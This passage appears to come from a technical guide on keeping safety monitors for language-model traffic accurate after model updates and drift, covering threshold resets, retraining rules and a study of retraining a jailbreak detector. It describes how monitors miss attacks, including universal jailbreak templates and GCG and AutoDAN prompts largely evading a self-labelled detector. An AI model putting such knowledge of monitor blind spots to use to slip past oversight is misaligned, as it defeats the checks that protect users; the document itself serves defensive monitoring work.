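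This doesn't explain why AUROC itself fell so much more often in Duan's tests. When Shire and Kim did their own LoRA fine-tuning, the median drop in AUROC was 0.009, a quarter of Duan's, and they couldn't explain the difference. One reason may be that Duan's probes read the activations at the last token of the prompt, while Shire and Kim's average over many tokens. When Shire and Kim tested a variant that read only the last position, one of their updates lowered AUROC by 0.048, but that variant also changed which layer was used.

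Their fine-tuning runs also suggest that updates meant to make a model safer may be especially likely to disrupt its monitor. After 25 steps of training on general instructions, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target, compared with 21 times after 25 steps on safety data.

Realignment did not reliably correct the threshold. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map, a regularised regression like the formula above and a pure rotation, and both preserved the ordering in every test. But with the old threshold, the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with the regression and in 13 of 27 with the rotation. A likely reason for the regression's results is that it predicts an average, which pulls extreme scores towards the middle. If benign scores keep their mean but their standard deviation shrinks from 1 to 0.85, the share above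 a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate falls to 0.3%, even though the order hasn't changed. The operator must therefore set a new threshold after realignment, preferably on prompts not used to fit the map.

An operator can check whether an update has changed the monitor's false-positive rate by running stored benign prompts through the updated model and counting how many score above the threshold. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, this check identified 94% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had changed by at least a factor of two, and cleared 89% of the others. A check based on Duan's AUROC limits identified 2% of these cases. A KS test on the same scores identified 97% but cleared only 54% of the others, because it responds to changes anywhere in the distribution.

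### Resetting the threshold: a worked case

Suppose the invented service's benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.326 flags 1% of them, or 995 a day. After a model update, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1.1. The old threshold is now only

(2.326 − 0.5) / 1.1 = 1.66

standard deviations above the mean, so the monitor flags 4.85% of benign requests, about 4,800 a day. The higher mean alone would have produced 3.4% and the wider spread alone 1.7%, so the operator has to measure both. In Shire and Kim's data, a model that used the mean and the spread predicted the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 cases, compared with 73% for the mean alone.

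The new threshold is 0.5 + 1.1 × 2.326 = 3.06, which flags 1% again. Real scores aren't exactly normal, so the operator scores trusted benign prompts with the updated model and sets the threshold at the value that 1% of them reach. With 1,000 prompts, the threshold depends on the ten highest scores, and the actual false-positive rate is typically off by about 0.3 percentage points, or 300 flags a day. With 5,000 prompts, the error is about 140 flags a day.

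Somebody must have checked the prompts used to set the threshold, because harmful prompts tend to rank highest. A random sample of 1,000 live requests would contain about five harmful ones. Setting the threshold at the top 1% of that sample would lower the catch rate from 90% to about 86% before any update. If attacks then doubled, the same rule would raise the threshold further, and the catch rate would fall to about 78%. Shire and Kim tested a method that sets the new threshold at the old one's equivalent rank in unlabelled traffic. When the harmful share of that traffic rose from 1% to 5%, the catch rate fell to between 21% and 32%.

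Jadhav and colleagues avoid this problem by moving their threshold only after successful runs, the only ones in which an alarm can be false. They raise the threshold a little if the run set off an alarm and lower it by a much smaller amount if it didn't. With their settings, the false-alarm rate over *N* successful runs stays within 21/*N* of its target, however the scores change. They point out that this guarantee doesn't cover detection.

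The catch rate can't be measured from benign prompts alone. Suppose harmful scores had a mean of 3.61 and a standard deviation of 1 before the update, which gives a 90% catch rate and an AUROC of 0.995. The table shows three possible sets of harmful scores after the update. The benign scores, and so the new threshold, are the same in all three.

| Harmful scores after the update | Catch rate at 2.326 | Catch rate at 3.06 | Missed per day at 3.06 | AUROC |
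|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move and spread out as the benign scores do | 97% | 90% | 50 | 0.995 |
| Stay where they were | 90% | 71% | 146 | 0.982 |
| Fall by 0.3 | 84% | 60% | 201 | 0.971 |

In the first case, resetting the threshold fully repairs the monitor. In the third, the false-positive rate is exactly on target and AUROC has fallen by only 0.024, half of what Duan counts as a big drop, but a monitor that worked well before the change now fails. Similar but less severe losses occur in practice. After the Mistral update with the 15% false-positive rate, the catch rate with a reset threshold was lower than before the update, falling from 39.6% to 35.1% on one dataset and from 71.3% to 62.6% on another. In the other seven cases where Shire and Kim reset the threshold after a first set of updates, the catch rate stayed close to its old level or rose.

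The operator can check the monitor's catch rate by running stored harmful prompts through the updated model. This is the right test here because only the model has changed, though it can't reveal new behaviour by users. With 500 prompts, a measured catch rate of 71% has a standard error of about two points, so it is easily distinguished from 90%. The operator still has to audit unflagged requests for kinds of attack that the stored set lacks.

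If the catch rate has fallen, the operator doesn't have to keep the 1% target. In the second case, keeping the old threshold would mean about 3,800 more false alarms a day but 96 fewer misses. That is worthwhile if the operator is willing to do about 40 extra reviews to catch one more harmful request. If no threshold gives an acceptable balance between false alarms and misses, the monitor's ordering of requests has got worse. The operator should then try realignment or a refit of the last layer, and measure both rates again before considering full retraining.

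## Rules for when to retrain

If cheap repairs fail, the operator needs a rule for when a full retraining is worthwhile. Suppose the operator of the invented service considers one retraining as bad as 1,500 missed harmful requests, taking into account labels, staff time, computing and the risk of releasing a new fault. There are four common kinds of rule.

| Rule | Retrain when | Information it needs | How it fails |
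|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | A set number of days has passed | The usual speed of decay | Retrains when nothing has changed and waits when something has |
| Drift alarm | Inputs or scores differ from the reference | Inputs and scores, but no labels | Reacts to harmless changes and misses rare harm and policy changes |
| Measured loss | The number of misses passes a limit | Labels on unflagged requests | Ignores what retraining costs and whether it would help |
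| Expected benefit | The misses it would avoid outweigh its cost | Labels, a cost in the same units, and a forecast | Depends on a forecast that may be wrong |

Retraining whenever measured loss passes a limit may not help, even though the loss is measured from labels. If harmful requests have become harder to tell from benign ones, a new monitor may miss just as many. A limit such as an 80% catch rate also doesn't account for the work of retraining, which could mean spending an hour refitting a probe or having 20 moderators relabel a classifier's training data.

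### The break-even rule

Let *m* be the number of misses a day that retraining would avoid, *D* the number of days until the next drift makes the new monitor out of date, and *C* the cost of retraining, measured in misses. Retraining is worthwhile if

*m* × *D* > *C*

If the next drift is 30 days away, retraining the weakened monitor avoids 50 × 30 = 1,500 misses, which equals the cost of retraining. Retraining the failing monitor avoids 150 × 30 = 4,500 misses, or three times the cost.

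Žliobaitė and colleagues proposed a similar comparison in 2015, as a return on investment for updating a model. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) reports that Žliobaitė's group showed an update is useful when the gain in performance outweighs the resources it uses. The group showed this by analysing past data and did not provide an algorithm for deciding whether to update as new data arrive.

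The simple rule assumes that the new monitor goes live at once. If labelling, training and testing take 14 days, the new monitor helps for only 16 of the 30 days. Replacing the weakened monitor then avoids 800 misses, which is no longer enough to justify retraining. Replacing the failing monitor avoids 2,400, so retraining is still worthwhile in that case.

The operator should also compare retraining with the best repair that takes less work, rather than with doing nothing. If a new threshold would prevent 30 of the weakened monitor's 50 extra misses a day, retraining would prevent only 20 more a day, or 600 over 30 days. A fallback also reduces the benefit of retraining. Suppose human review brings the failing monitor's catch rate back to 90%, and the operator considers a day of review as bad as 60 misses. Retraining then saves the equivalent of 60 misses a day instead of 150, so it takes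 25 days to break even instead of 10.

The operator rarely knows *m* and has to average over its possible values. If there is a one in three chance that the monitor is failing and it is otherwise healthy, the expected value of *m* is 50 misses a day, so retraining only breaks even over 30 days. It makes sense to collect extra labels for a day or two first, since waiting leads to an expected 50 misses a day and the labels may show that retraining is unnecessary.

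### The best schedule for steady decay

Suppose a monitor gets worse at a steady rate, with *a* more misses each day than the day before. After *t* days it has *at* extra misses a day. If the operator retrains every *T* days, the extra misses between one retraining and the next add up to *aT*²/2. Adding the cost of one retraining and dividing by *T* gives the average cost per day:

*C*/*T* + *aT*/2

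The first term falls as the interval gets longer and the second rises. The sum is lowest where its derivative, −*C*/*T*² + *a*/2, is zero, which gives

*T* = √(2*C*/*a*)

With *C* = 1,500 and *a* = 2, the best interval is √1,500, or about 39 days. The average loss is then about 77 misses a day, half from retraining and half from decay. Just before each retraining, decay has added about 77 misses a day, lowering the monitor's catch rate from 90% to about 75%.

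Small errors in the retraining interval add little to the average cost. An interval *k* times the best one multiplies that cost by (*k* + 1/*k*)/2, so an interval twice or half as long as the best one costs 25% more, and one that is 50% too long costs only 8% more. The best interval is proportional to the square root of the cost of retraining, so an operator who overestimates that cost by a factor of four will choose an interval only twice as long as the best one.

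The time it takes to release a monitor adds misses but doesn't affect the best interval. If every new monitor goes live 14 days after its training data end, it starts with 28 extra misses a day, which raises the average by 28 a day whatever the interval. An operator with a slow release process may therefore gain more from speeding it up than from adjusting the schedule.

### When drift is sudden

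A fixed schedule works badly when a monitor works well for months and then fails overnight. Suppose the invented service has one such failure a year, on a random day, causing 150 extra misses a day until the next retraining. With an interval of *T* days, the average wait from failure to retraining is *T*/2, so the schedule formula still applies if *a* is 150/365, or about 0.41. The best interval is then about 85 days. Over a year, the retraining burden is equivalent to about 6,400 misses and the failure causes about 6,400 extra misses on average, for a total of about 12,800.

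An operator who notices the failure after four days and retrains once would have 600 extra misses and a retraining cost of 1,500, for a total of 2,100. Even the best schedule has a total six times as high, because most of its retrainings replace a monitor that still works. Both totals leave out the two weeks needed to release a monitor, which would add 2,100 misses to each.

Retraining after a false alarm costs 1,500, so doing it about seven times a year would cancel this advantage. The daily check on misses just below the threshold gives about one false alarm a month, and retraining after each of them would cost 18,000 a year. An alarm should therefore lead to more labelling, and only a confirmed rise in misses should lead to retraining.

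The operator can also add up the extra misses since the last retraining and retrain when the total reaches *C*. Under steady decay, this gives the best schedule even if the operator doesn't know *a*, because *aT*²/2 equals *C* at the best interval. After a sudden failure that adds 150 misses a day, the total reaches 1,500 in ten days, and the full loss is 3,000 misses, counting the retraining as 1,500. The operator still has to measure the misses and know how many a healthy monitor would have. If that baseline is too low by five a day, the error alone will trigger a retraining after 300 days.

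### CARA: learning a threshold from past costs

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis designed the Cost-Aware Retraining Algorithm (CARA) to learn such thresholds from a system's history. CARA handles a stream of labelled examples and a stream of unlabelled queries that the model has to answer. Drift in the labelled examples matters only if it affects the queries. If the prices of studio flats change, for example, a model whose users ask only about mansions doesn't need retraining.

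For each query *q*, CARA estimates the expected loss by averaging the model's losses on the labelled examples, weighted by how similar each example is to the query:

ψ(*q*) = average over labelled examples (*x*, *y*) of similarity(*q*, *x*) × loss(*x*, *y*)

It adds this up over all current queries, then subtracts the same sum calculated with the labelled data from when the model was trained. The difference is the staleness cost. The subtraction matters because users may start asking harder questions while the right answers stay the same. The model then makes more errors, but a new model trained on the same kind of data would make them too.

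CARA replays past batches, calculates the cost of each possible sequence of decisions, and picks the parameter that would have given the lowest total. In one version, the parameter is a threshold on the current staleness cost. In another, it is a threshold on the staleness cost added up since the last retraining, and in a third, it is a fixed interval between retrainings. The table shows how much more each method cost than the best sequence in hindsight, averaged over a range of retraining costs.

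| Data | CARA with a threshold | CARA with a fixed interval | Never retrain | ADWIN alarm | DDM alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 8% | 64% | 17% | 286% | 157% |
| Flight delays | 6% | 5% | 141% | 86% | 100% |
| Forest cover | 26% | 38% | 189% | 74% | 57% |

On the electricity data, never retraining was far cheaper than retraining after every drift alarm. The drift detector ADWIN triggered 20 retrainings on average, while the best sequence in hindsight had between two and three. On the flight data, a fixed interval did slightly better than a threshold. Neither a fixed interval nor a threshold is best everywhere, so the operator needs past data to choose between them.

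These percentages favour CARA because they are calculated using its own estimate of staleness, which the drift alarms were not designed to reduce. The paper's averages don't support the claim in its summary that CARA was more accurate than the alarms on real data. The threshold version had an average accuracy of 68%, 60% and 66% on the three datasets, compared with 72%, 62% and 80% for ADWIN. So CARA gave up some accuracy in return for fewer retrainings on two of the datasets. On the flight data, it retrained slightly more often than ADWIN.

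Mahadevan and Mathioudakis also tested a rule that retrains only if the staleness cost of a single batch exceeds the cost of retraining. With daily batches, this rule would never retrain the invented service's monitor, because even a monitor that caught nothing would have only 450 extra misses a day, too few to exceed the cost of retraining. In one simulation of gradual concept drift, the rule's total cost was 185% higher than that of the best sequence, compared with 46% higher for the threshold version of CARA.

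### UPF: forecasting the monitor the operator does not have yet

CARA estimates how stale the present model is but doesn't predict how well a new one would perform. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, forecast both. They divide time into periods and define the total cost as

cost ratio × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in all periods

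The cost ratio is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of a period in which every decision is wrong. If the invented service counts only misses and uses months as periods, a month of wrong decisions costs 15,000 misses, one for each harmful request. One retraining costs the equivalent of 1,500 misses, so the cost ratio is 1,500/15,000 = 0.1.

The Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster (UPF) starts with a table of each past model's error rate on each later batch of data. A simple linear regression predicts the missing entries, including those for models not yet trained. The regression's inputs are when the model was trained, when it is in use, the time between the two, and a summary of the drift. UPF turns each prediction into a probability distribution, then calculates the total future cost of retraining now and of keeping the current model, assuming it makes later decisions by the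 same rule. It retrains if the 95th percentile of the cost is lower with retraining.

Regol and colleagues tested UPF on five real and two synthetic datasets. Averaged over a range of cost ratios, UPF had the lowest total cost on six of them, and CARA did slightly better on the seventh, which recorded flight delays. On the electricity data with a cost ratio of 0.1, UPF retrained 2.5 times on average and had a total cost of 2.24, compared with 2.39 for the best drift alarm reported for that setting and 2.54 to 2.73 for the versions of CARA. The best retraining schedule in hindsight retrained 5.6 times and had a total cost of 1.93, so UPF still retrained too rarely. With a cost ratio of 0.9, UPF almost never retrained, which was correct.

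They also prove an upper limit on how many retrainings can be worthwhile over *T* periods:

*T* − √(cost ratio / *L*)

Here *L* is the largest difference in error rate, on the same data, between models trained one period apart. The limit is too loose to help much. If the operator decides each month for a year whether to retrain, and *L* is five percentage points, the limit rules out retraining only when the cost ratio exceeds 6, which is 60 times the ratio for the invented service.

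An operator could use UPF for a safety monitor by training monitors on successive months of old data and testing each on the months that followed. The operator would have to train several monitors before making the first forecast, but wouldn't have to release them. UPF's main experiments used seven earlier periods. The measured error rates would be noisy because so few requests are harmful. Even with enough labels, a regression on past performance can predict gradual decay but not the date of a new jailbreak.

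### Separating recalibration from retraining

The rules so far treat every update as a full retraining. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, present a rule that can also choose recalibration, which they count as one unit of cost compared with five for retraining. It measures drift in the inputs and compares it with two thresholds:

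- If drift is low, it does nothing.
- If drift is moderate, it recalibrates, but only if the calibration error has passed a limit.
- If drift is severe, it retrains, and also recalibrates if either the calibration error or AUROC has passed its limit.

They tested the rule on 1.35 million loans, with one decision a year from 2010 to 2018. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual default rates. Volatility is the sum of the average absolute yearly changes in AUROC and calibration error.

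| Policy | Mean AUROC | Mean calibration error | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Drift-triggered rule | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

The drift-triggered rule achieved most of the gain in AUROC for about a quarter of the cost of retraining every year. Rahman and Tabassum attribute its cost of 12 units to one retraining and two recalibrations, but those should add up to only seven. The other five may be for the initial training. Recalibrating every year did not improve AUROC, and it made calibration less steady from year to year.

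The comparison is weak evidence for the rule. Rahman and Tabassum chose the thresholds by trying 69 combinations on the same nine years they report results for, and the confidence intervals for volatility overlap. They also assume that all of a year's loan outcomes are known when the year ends. Low volatility isn't a sensible goal for a safety monitor, because a monitor with a steady catch rate of 60% has no volatility, and repairing it would increase volatility.

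The order of the checks is a bigger problem. Because the rule checks input drift first, it does nothing about a collapse in AUROC if the inputs look unchanged, as they would after a policy revision. It also retrains after severe drift even if neither measure has passed its limit. For a safety monitor, the operator should check labelled errors first, then try repairs that take less work before retraining.

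### Keeping to a budget

An operator with a fixed amount of computing or labels may find it hard to say how many misses a retraining must prevent to be worthwhile. *RCCDA* (2025) presents an update policy for this case. It uses Lyapunov optimisation, a method from control theory that turns a long-run limit on resource use into a decision at each step. Such methods typically keep a running total of use above the limit, which rises after each update and falls as time passes. The policy updates only if the expected gain is large enough to justify the current total, so the gain required goes up after a retraining and gradually comes down again.

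*RCCDA* proves that its policy keeps to its resource limits, and reports experiments in which the policy had better accuracy and recovered from drift faster than the baselines. The policy's threshold depends on an estimate, and errors in it can lead to worse decisions. The proof also doesn't establish that the resource limits allow enough retraining. If the invented service allows one retraining every 85 days and the monitor fails a week after the last one, the limit may delay a retraining that should happen at once under the break-even rule.

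### Drift2Act: beliefs, a certificate and a fallback

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) combines most of these ideas in a controller called Drift2Act. The controller chooses among doing nothing, recalibrating, adapting the model without labels, buying labels, retraining, rolling back, and abstaining so that a person decides. It uses unlabelled evidence to estimate what kind of drift is happening, and a small labelled sample to decide whether the system may continue to operate normally.

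The controller assigns a probability to each of four conditions: no drift, covariate drift, concept drift, and drift that affects only a subgroup of inputs. At each step, it first adjusts these probabilities for how often one condition follows another. It then multiplies each by the likelihood of the new evidence under that condition, and rescales them to add up to 100%. The evidence includes MMD on the embeddings, changes in the model's confidence, and calibration error once labels arrive.

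Suppose the probabilities before the new evidence are 85% for no drift and 5% for each of the three kinds of drift. The evidence is ten times as likely under covariate drift as under no drift, and four times as likely under each of the other two. The new probabilities are 49% for no drift, 29% for covariate drift and 11% for each of the others. No drift is still the most likely condition because it started out much more likely.

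Lamaakal and colleagues tabulate the expected benefit of each action under each kind of drift, estimated from 200 simulated drift episodes per dataset. A gain of 1 means that the error rate fell by ten percentage points after 150 steps. Retraining has a gain of 0.85 under covariate drift and 1.05 under concept drift. The controller averages each action's gains, weighted by the probability it assigns to each kind of drift, then subtracts a weighted cost and a penalty for actions likely to leave the system without a valid certificate.

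In the example, the average gain is 0.20 for recalibrating, 0.30 for adapting without labels and 0.29 for buying eight labels. The costs are 0.2, 1.0 and 0.4, respectively. If the weight on cost is 0.1 and there is no penalty, buying eight labels has the highest net value, at 0.25. This calculation covers only the next decision, whereas a Markov decision process can be used to plan over many steps.

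### How the certificate controls the fallback

The controller makes this comparison only while it has a valid risk certificate, which is an upper bound on the recent error rate. It selects *n* examples at random from a window of 1,024, obtains their labels and calculates

*U*_t = error rate in the sample + √(ln(π²*n*² / (6δ_t)) / (2*n*))

Here δ_t = 6δ/(π²*t*²), where δ is the chance of error allowed over the whole run, 5% in the experiments. If *U*_t is at most 20%, the controller may choose any of the four lighter actions: doing nothing, recalibrating, adapting or buying labels. Otherwise, it abstains and schedules a rollback or retraining.

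Cooldowns make the controller wait at least 400 steps between rollbacks and 800 between retrainings. It can request at most 3,000 labels in total, and each takes 50 steps to arrive. It requests 8 labels when conditions look stable, 32 when the evidence of drift is strong or the certificate is close to its limit, and 64 when the certificate is above that limit.

When the certificate fails, the controller ranks rollback above retraining, whatever kind of drift it estimates is most likely. A rollback helps only if a release caused the damage, so an operator should check the release log first.

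The proof in the paper's appendix covers a moving window whose risk changes, as long as the sampling is uniform. At each step, it treats the losses in the current window as fixed, so the only randomness comes from which examples the controller samples. It allows a failure probability of δ_t at step *t*, and these probabilities add up to no more than δ over all steps. With probability at least 95%, *U*_t is therefore above the true average loss of every window. The guarantee applies to each window as it moves, instead of to the running average that many confidence sequences follow.

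But the average loss over a window can lag behind the present risk. Suppose the error rate jumps from 5% to 40%. The window's average passes 20% only once 439 of its 1,024 examples come from after the jump. Since the window ends 50 steps in the past to allow for label delay, this takes about 490 steps. The controller may react sooner because its bound includes a margin for uncertainty, but the guarantee doesn't require it to. Lamaakal and colleagues acknowledge that a long window can mix old and new conditions and delay detection.

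### What the Drift2Act results support

The main experiments used three image datasets. The table gives the results for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. A violation is a step on which the system's error rate on the decisions it makes itself is above 20%. Recovery time is the number of steps from the start of drift until that rate falls back to 20% or below.

| Method | Cost | Violations | Recovery time |
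|---|---|---|---|
| Drift alarm without any action | 3.2 | 46 | 210 |
| Adapt at every step | 58.0 | 3 | 74 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 96 |
| Controller without the certificate | 18.7 | 7 | 98 |
| Full controller | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |

The full controller also had one violation on DomainNet, a set of pictures in different styles, and none on a synthetic dataset. In further tests on Camelyon17, replacing the probabilities with a single drift score led to four violations. With a budget of 1,000 labels instead of 3,000, the controller had two violations, and recovery took 86 steps.

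However, these results don't fit the paper's own definitions. A recovery time of 62 steps means that the error rate stayed above 20% for 62 steps after the drift began, which would be at least 62 violations, but the paper reports zero. The results also conflict with the certificate's formula. With 64 labels, the most the controller requests, the margin for uncertainty is 31 percentage points at the first step and grows after that. Even an error-free sample would give a bound above the 20% limit, so the controller would always abstain. Passing would take about 180 error-free labels at the first step and about 370 at step 1,000. Either the experiments used a different procedure or the reported numbers are wrong, so the results are not good evidence that Drift2Act works.

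Making normal operation depend on a labelled check is still useful. But a safety monitor's certificate can't use total error, because a monitor that never flagged anything would easily meet a 20% limit.

The operator could instead certify that at most 0.1% of unflagged requests are harmful, which is about the weakened monitor's rate. Drift2Act's formula would require more than 18 million labels for this, even if none revealed a miss. An exact binomial bound, which suits rare events much better, requires about 3,000 labels without a miss for a single check at 95% confidence. But a healthy monitor would have one or two misses in a sample of that size, so it would usually fail the check and trigger an unnecessary fallback. To avoid this, the operator has to use a larger sample, concentrate the labels near the threshold or accept a looser limit.

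## Retraining and replacing the monitor

After deciding to retrain, the operator has to choose training data, wait for labels, test the new monitor and try it on live traffic, all while the old monitor stays in service.

### Choosing the training data

Examples collected after the drift began represent the traffic the new monitor will face, but at first they are few and many lack labels. There are plenty of older examples, though some represent traffic that no longer exists. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) compared rules for updating classifiers on 13 streams of tabular data, such as electricity prices and insect-sensor readings. In one group of streams, lengthening the training window from 2,700 to 4,000 examples gained about 3,100 correct predictions per stream. On two insect streams, it lost about 43,500 per stream because the longer window covered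 more of the changes in the data. The operator should therefore test several window lengths on past traffic before choosing one.

At the invented service, most of the labelled harmful examples are ones the old monitor caught. In two weeks at an 80% catch rate, reviewers confirm 5,600 catches, while the audit just below the threshold finds about 420 misses. Misses make up 7% of these labelled examples but 20% of the harmful traffic, so the new monitor would mostly learn to catch what the old one already caught. The audit's sampling weights partly correct for this, but some are too large to use safely in training. A miss from far below the threshold has a weight of 195, which is right for estimating a total but in training would make one odd example count as much as 195 others. It is safer to cap the weight and look for more examples of the same kind.

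Labelling all the new traffic would avoid the problem. *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026) reports a test of this on a classifier that identifies internet-connected devices from their network traffic. Weekly retraining on all traffic so far prevented almost all of the classifier's decline in performance, but it required about 3.4 million labels over two years. At 1,000 labels a day, the invented service could label 730,000 of its 73 million requests in that time.

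When adding new training data, the operator should keep examples of every known kind of harm and set others aside for testing. A kind of attack may be missing from recent traffic only because the present monitor catches it, and it can return if the new monitor can't detect it. After a policy revision, somebody has to relabel these examples, or the new monitor will learn the old policy. Corrupted training data can also make an updated monitor worse than the one it replaces.

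### JailbreaksOverTime: retraining a jailbreak detector

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) directly tested retraining a safety monitor. The monitor detects universal jailbreaks, reusable texts that get a language model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. The dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts, dated from February to December 2023.

The benign prompts come from real conversations with a public chatbot. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from online communities and have real dates, but the other 3,000 are simulated. Piet and colleagues took 76 jailbreak templates from a website where users voted for the ones that worked. For each day they drew ten, some by total votes and some by how fast the votes were rising, and added a different harmful request to each. The dates of these jailbreaks therefore come from a model of how jailbreaks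 spread. The same templates recur for months, which probably makes the drift easier to follow than in live traffic.

The team fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the first month of labelled data. Without retraining, the monitor's miss rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. At the invented service, misses would rise from one a day to about 28. The team then tried retraining every week on all the data so far. In one version, people labelled every new prompt. In the other, which the team calls self-labelling, the previous week's monitor labelled them, and people labelled only the first month's data.

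| Monitor | Catch rate at 1% false positives | Catch rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen after the first month | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Self-labelling matched human labelling at no labelling cost. In the last month of data, the self-labelled monitor caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at the stricter setting even when retrained only once a month, compared with 94.5% for the frozen monitor.

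The result depended on a good start. The next table shows catch rates when the first monitor had only one week of human-labelled data.

| Monitor | False-positive rate | Weekly retraining | Monthly | Bimonthly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 1% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Human labels | 1% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Own labels | 1% | 97.5% | 96.7% | 96.3% |
| Frozen | 0.3% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
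| Human labels | 0.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Own labels | 0.3% | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95.5% |

At a 1% false-positive rate, a monitor retrained on its own labels performed worse than a frozen one, and longer retraining intervals made it worse. This monitor could not reach a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The team ran these tests only once, and the frozen monitor's result in the main experiment was uncertain by two percentage points, so the half-point gap at weekly retraining may be due to chance. The advantage of human labels is clearer, since retraining on them kept the catch rate at 99.6% or more at every interval.

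Two other tests by Piet and colleagues are relevant to operators who want to save computing. In the first, which again started from a full month of labels, they retrained the monitor on only the half of the data it was least sure about. Its catch rate at 1% false positives was 97.8%, slightly below the frozen monitor's 98.0%. In the second, they trained only a classification layer on top of a fixed language model, which is close to how a probe works. Human labels raised that monitor's catch rate from 96.4% to 99.9%, but self-labelling lowered it to 95.6%. Self-labelling's success with the fully fine-tuned model is therefore not good evidence that it would work for a probe.

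### How self-labelling preserves mistakes

When a self-labelling monitor misses a harmful request, the request enters the training data as benign. The next monitor learns to pass similar requests.

Suppose an attack changes its wording in steps, and a monitor trained on one version detects the next version but not the one after that. If the operator retrains the monitor on its own labels after every step, it labels each version correctly, even when the wording is far from the original. If the operator skips one retraining, the monitor labels the newest version benign, and every later retraining repeats the error. This would explain why longer intervals between retrainings hurt self-labelling but barely affected retraining on human labels.

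Research on malware detection has found the same limits. *ADAPT* (2025) cites a mathematical bound on the errors of repeated self-training. The bound holds only if drift is gradual, the share of malware stays constant, and the first model is reasonably accurate. In the same analysis, misses grow faster than false alarms because malware changes more than benign software. *LFreeDA* (2025) warns of "self-poisoning" under severe drift, in which a model's errors spread quickly through the labels it generates for its own training.

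A sudden new attack breaks the assumption of gradual drift. Piet and colleagues tested their self-labelled monitor on two automated attacks, GCG and AutoDAN, that were absent from its data. Among prompts that drew a harmful reply, it caught 14% of those from GCG and 10% of those from AutoDAN. If such attacks became common, most would enter the training data labelled as benign. Self-labelling also can't adapt the monitor to a revised policy, because the monitor's labels still reflect the old one.

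When harm is rare, a larger share of the requests a monitor labels harmful are also likely to be benign, and JailbreaksOverTime hardly tests this problem. About one in six of its prompts is a jailbreak, so if a monitor had a 1% false-positive rate, about 95% of the prompts it labeled harmful would be jailbreaks. At the invented service, the weakened monitor flags 2,800 harmful and 6,965 benign requests a week, so 71% of the requests it labels harmful would be benign. Reviewers already read the flagged requests and can correct those labels, but the 700 harmful requests the monitor misses each week would still go into the training data as benign unless the audit found them.

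The operator can reduce this risk by getting labels from a system that makes different mistakes. Piet and colleagues built one called active monitoring, which starts from prompts that drew a harmful reply. A language model separates each prompt's reusable text from its harmful request. The system combines that text with ten other harmful requests and sends them to a model. If the replies cover at least five kinds of harm, it labels the original prompt a jailbreak. Active monitoring caught 79% of the GCG prompts and 51% of the AutoDAN prompts that drew harmful replies. It was worse than the self-labelled monitor on familiar jailbreaks, catching 81.5% at 1% false positives, partly because it ignores attempts that fail.

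An operator who self-labels also needs to know when to pause retraining. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes a detector that compares incoming attacks with known sources. When the detector raises an alarm, the operator escalates, adds a new source or recalibrates. If the monitor is self-labelling, the operator should also stop retraining until people have labelled some of the new prompts. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers do not adapt to the monitor, so their results don't show how well self-labelling works against attackers who do.

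### Testing the new monitor before release

A new monitor should pass offline tests before it makes decisions on live traffic. *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (2026) describes such a gate for document classification. The operator lists critical labels, the classes where errors are most serious. The gate blocks a new classifier if its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is lower than the old one's on any of these labels. It also blocks a new classifier that does worse than the old one on a frozen test set, which is never used for training. Retrainings that start automatically wait for review.

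Blocking a new classifier for any drop in its score on a critical label is too strict when test sets are small. A classifier exactly as good as the old one will, by chance, score lower on a given label nearly half the time. With five critical labels and independent results, it would be blocked about 97% of the time. A better rule allows a small drop, as *Regime-Conditional Verification* does for refitted probes, but measures it from a fixed standard. If each update only has to come within one percentage point of the last, ten updates could lower the catch rate from 90% to 80%.

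The new monitor also needs its own threshold, because its scores may be on a different scale. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a threshold chosen on curated benign prompts may not give the same false-positive rate on real chatbot traffic. The operator should set the threshold on reviewed live requests, then check the false-positive rate separately for different groups of benign users. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that an earlier generation of Anthropic's classifiers had a false-positive rate of 1.50% on one set of chemistry questions and 26.05% on a harder set. If few users ask hard chemistry questions, an average over all benign traffic would hide the higher rate.

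### Comparing both monitors on the same cases

The operator can compare two monitors with fewer labels by running both on the same cases. Cases that both get right, or both get wrong, don't show which is better. McNemar's paired test uses only the others. If the new monitor alone is right on *a* cases and the old one alone on *b*, then

*z* = (*a* − *b*) / √(*a* + *b*)

If the two are equally accurate, each of these cases is like a fair coin toss, and *z* is usually between −2 and 2.

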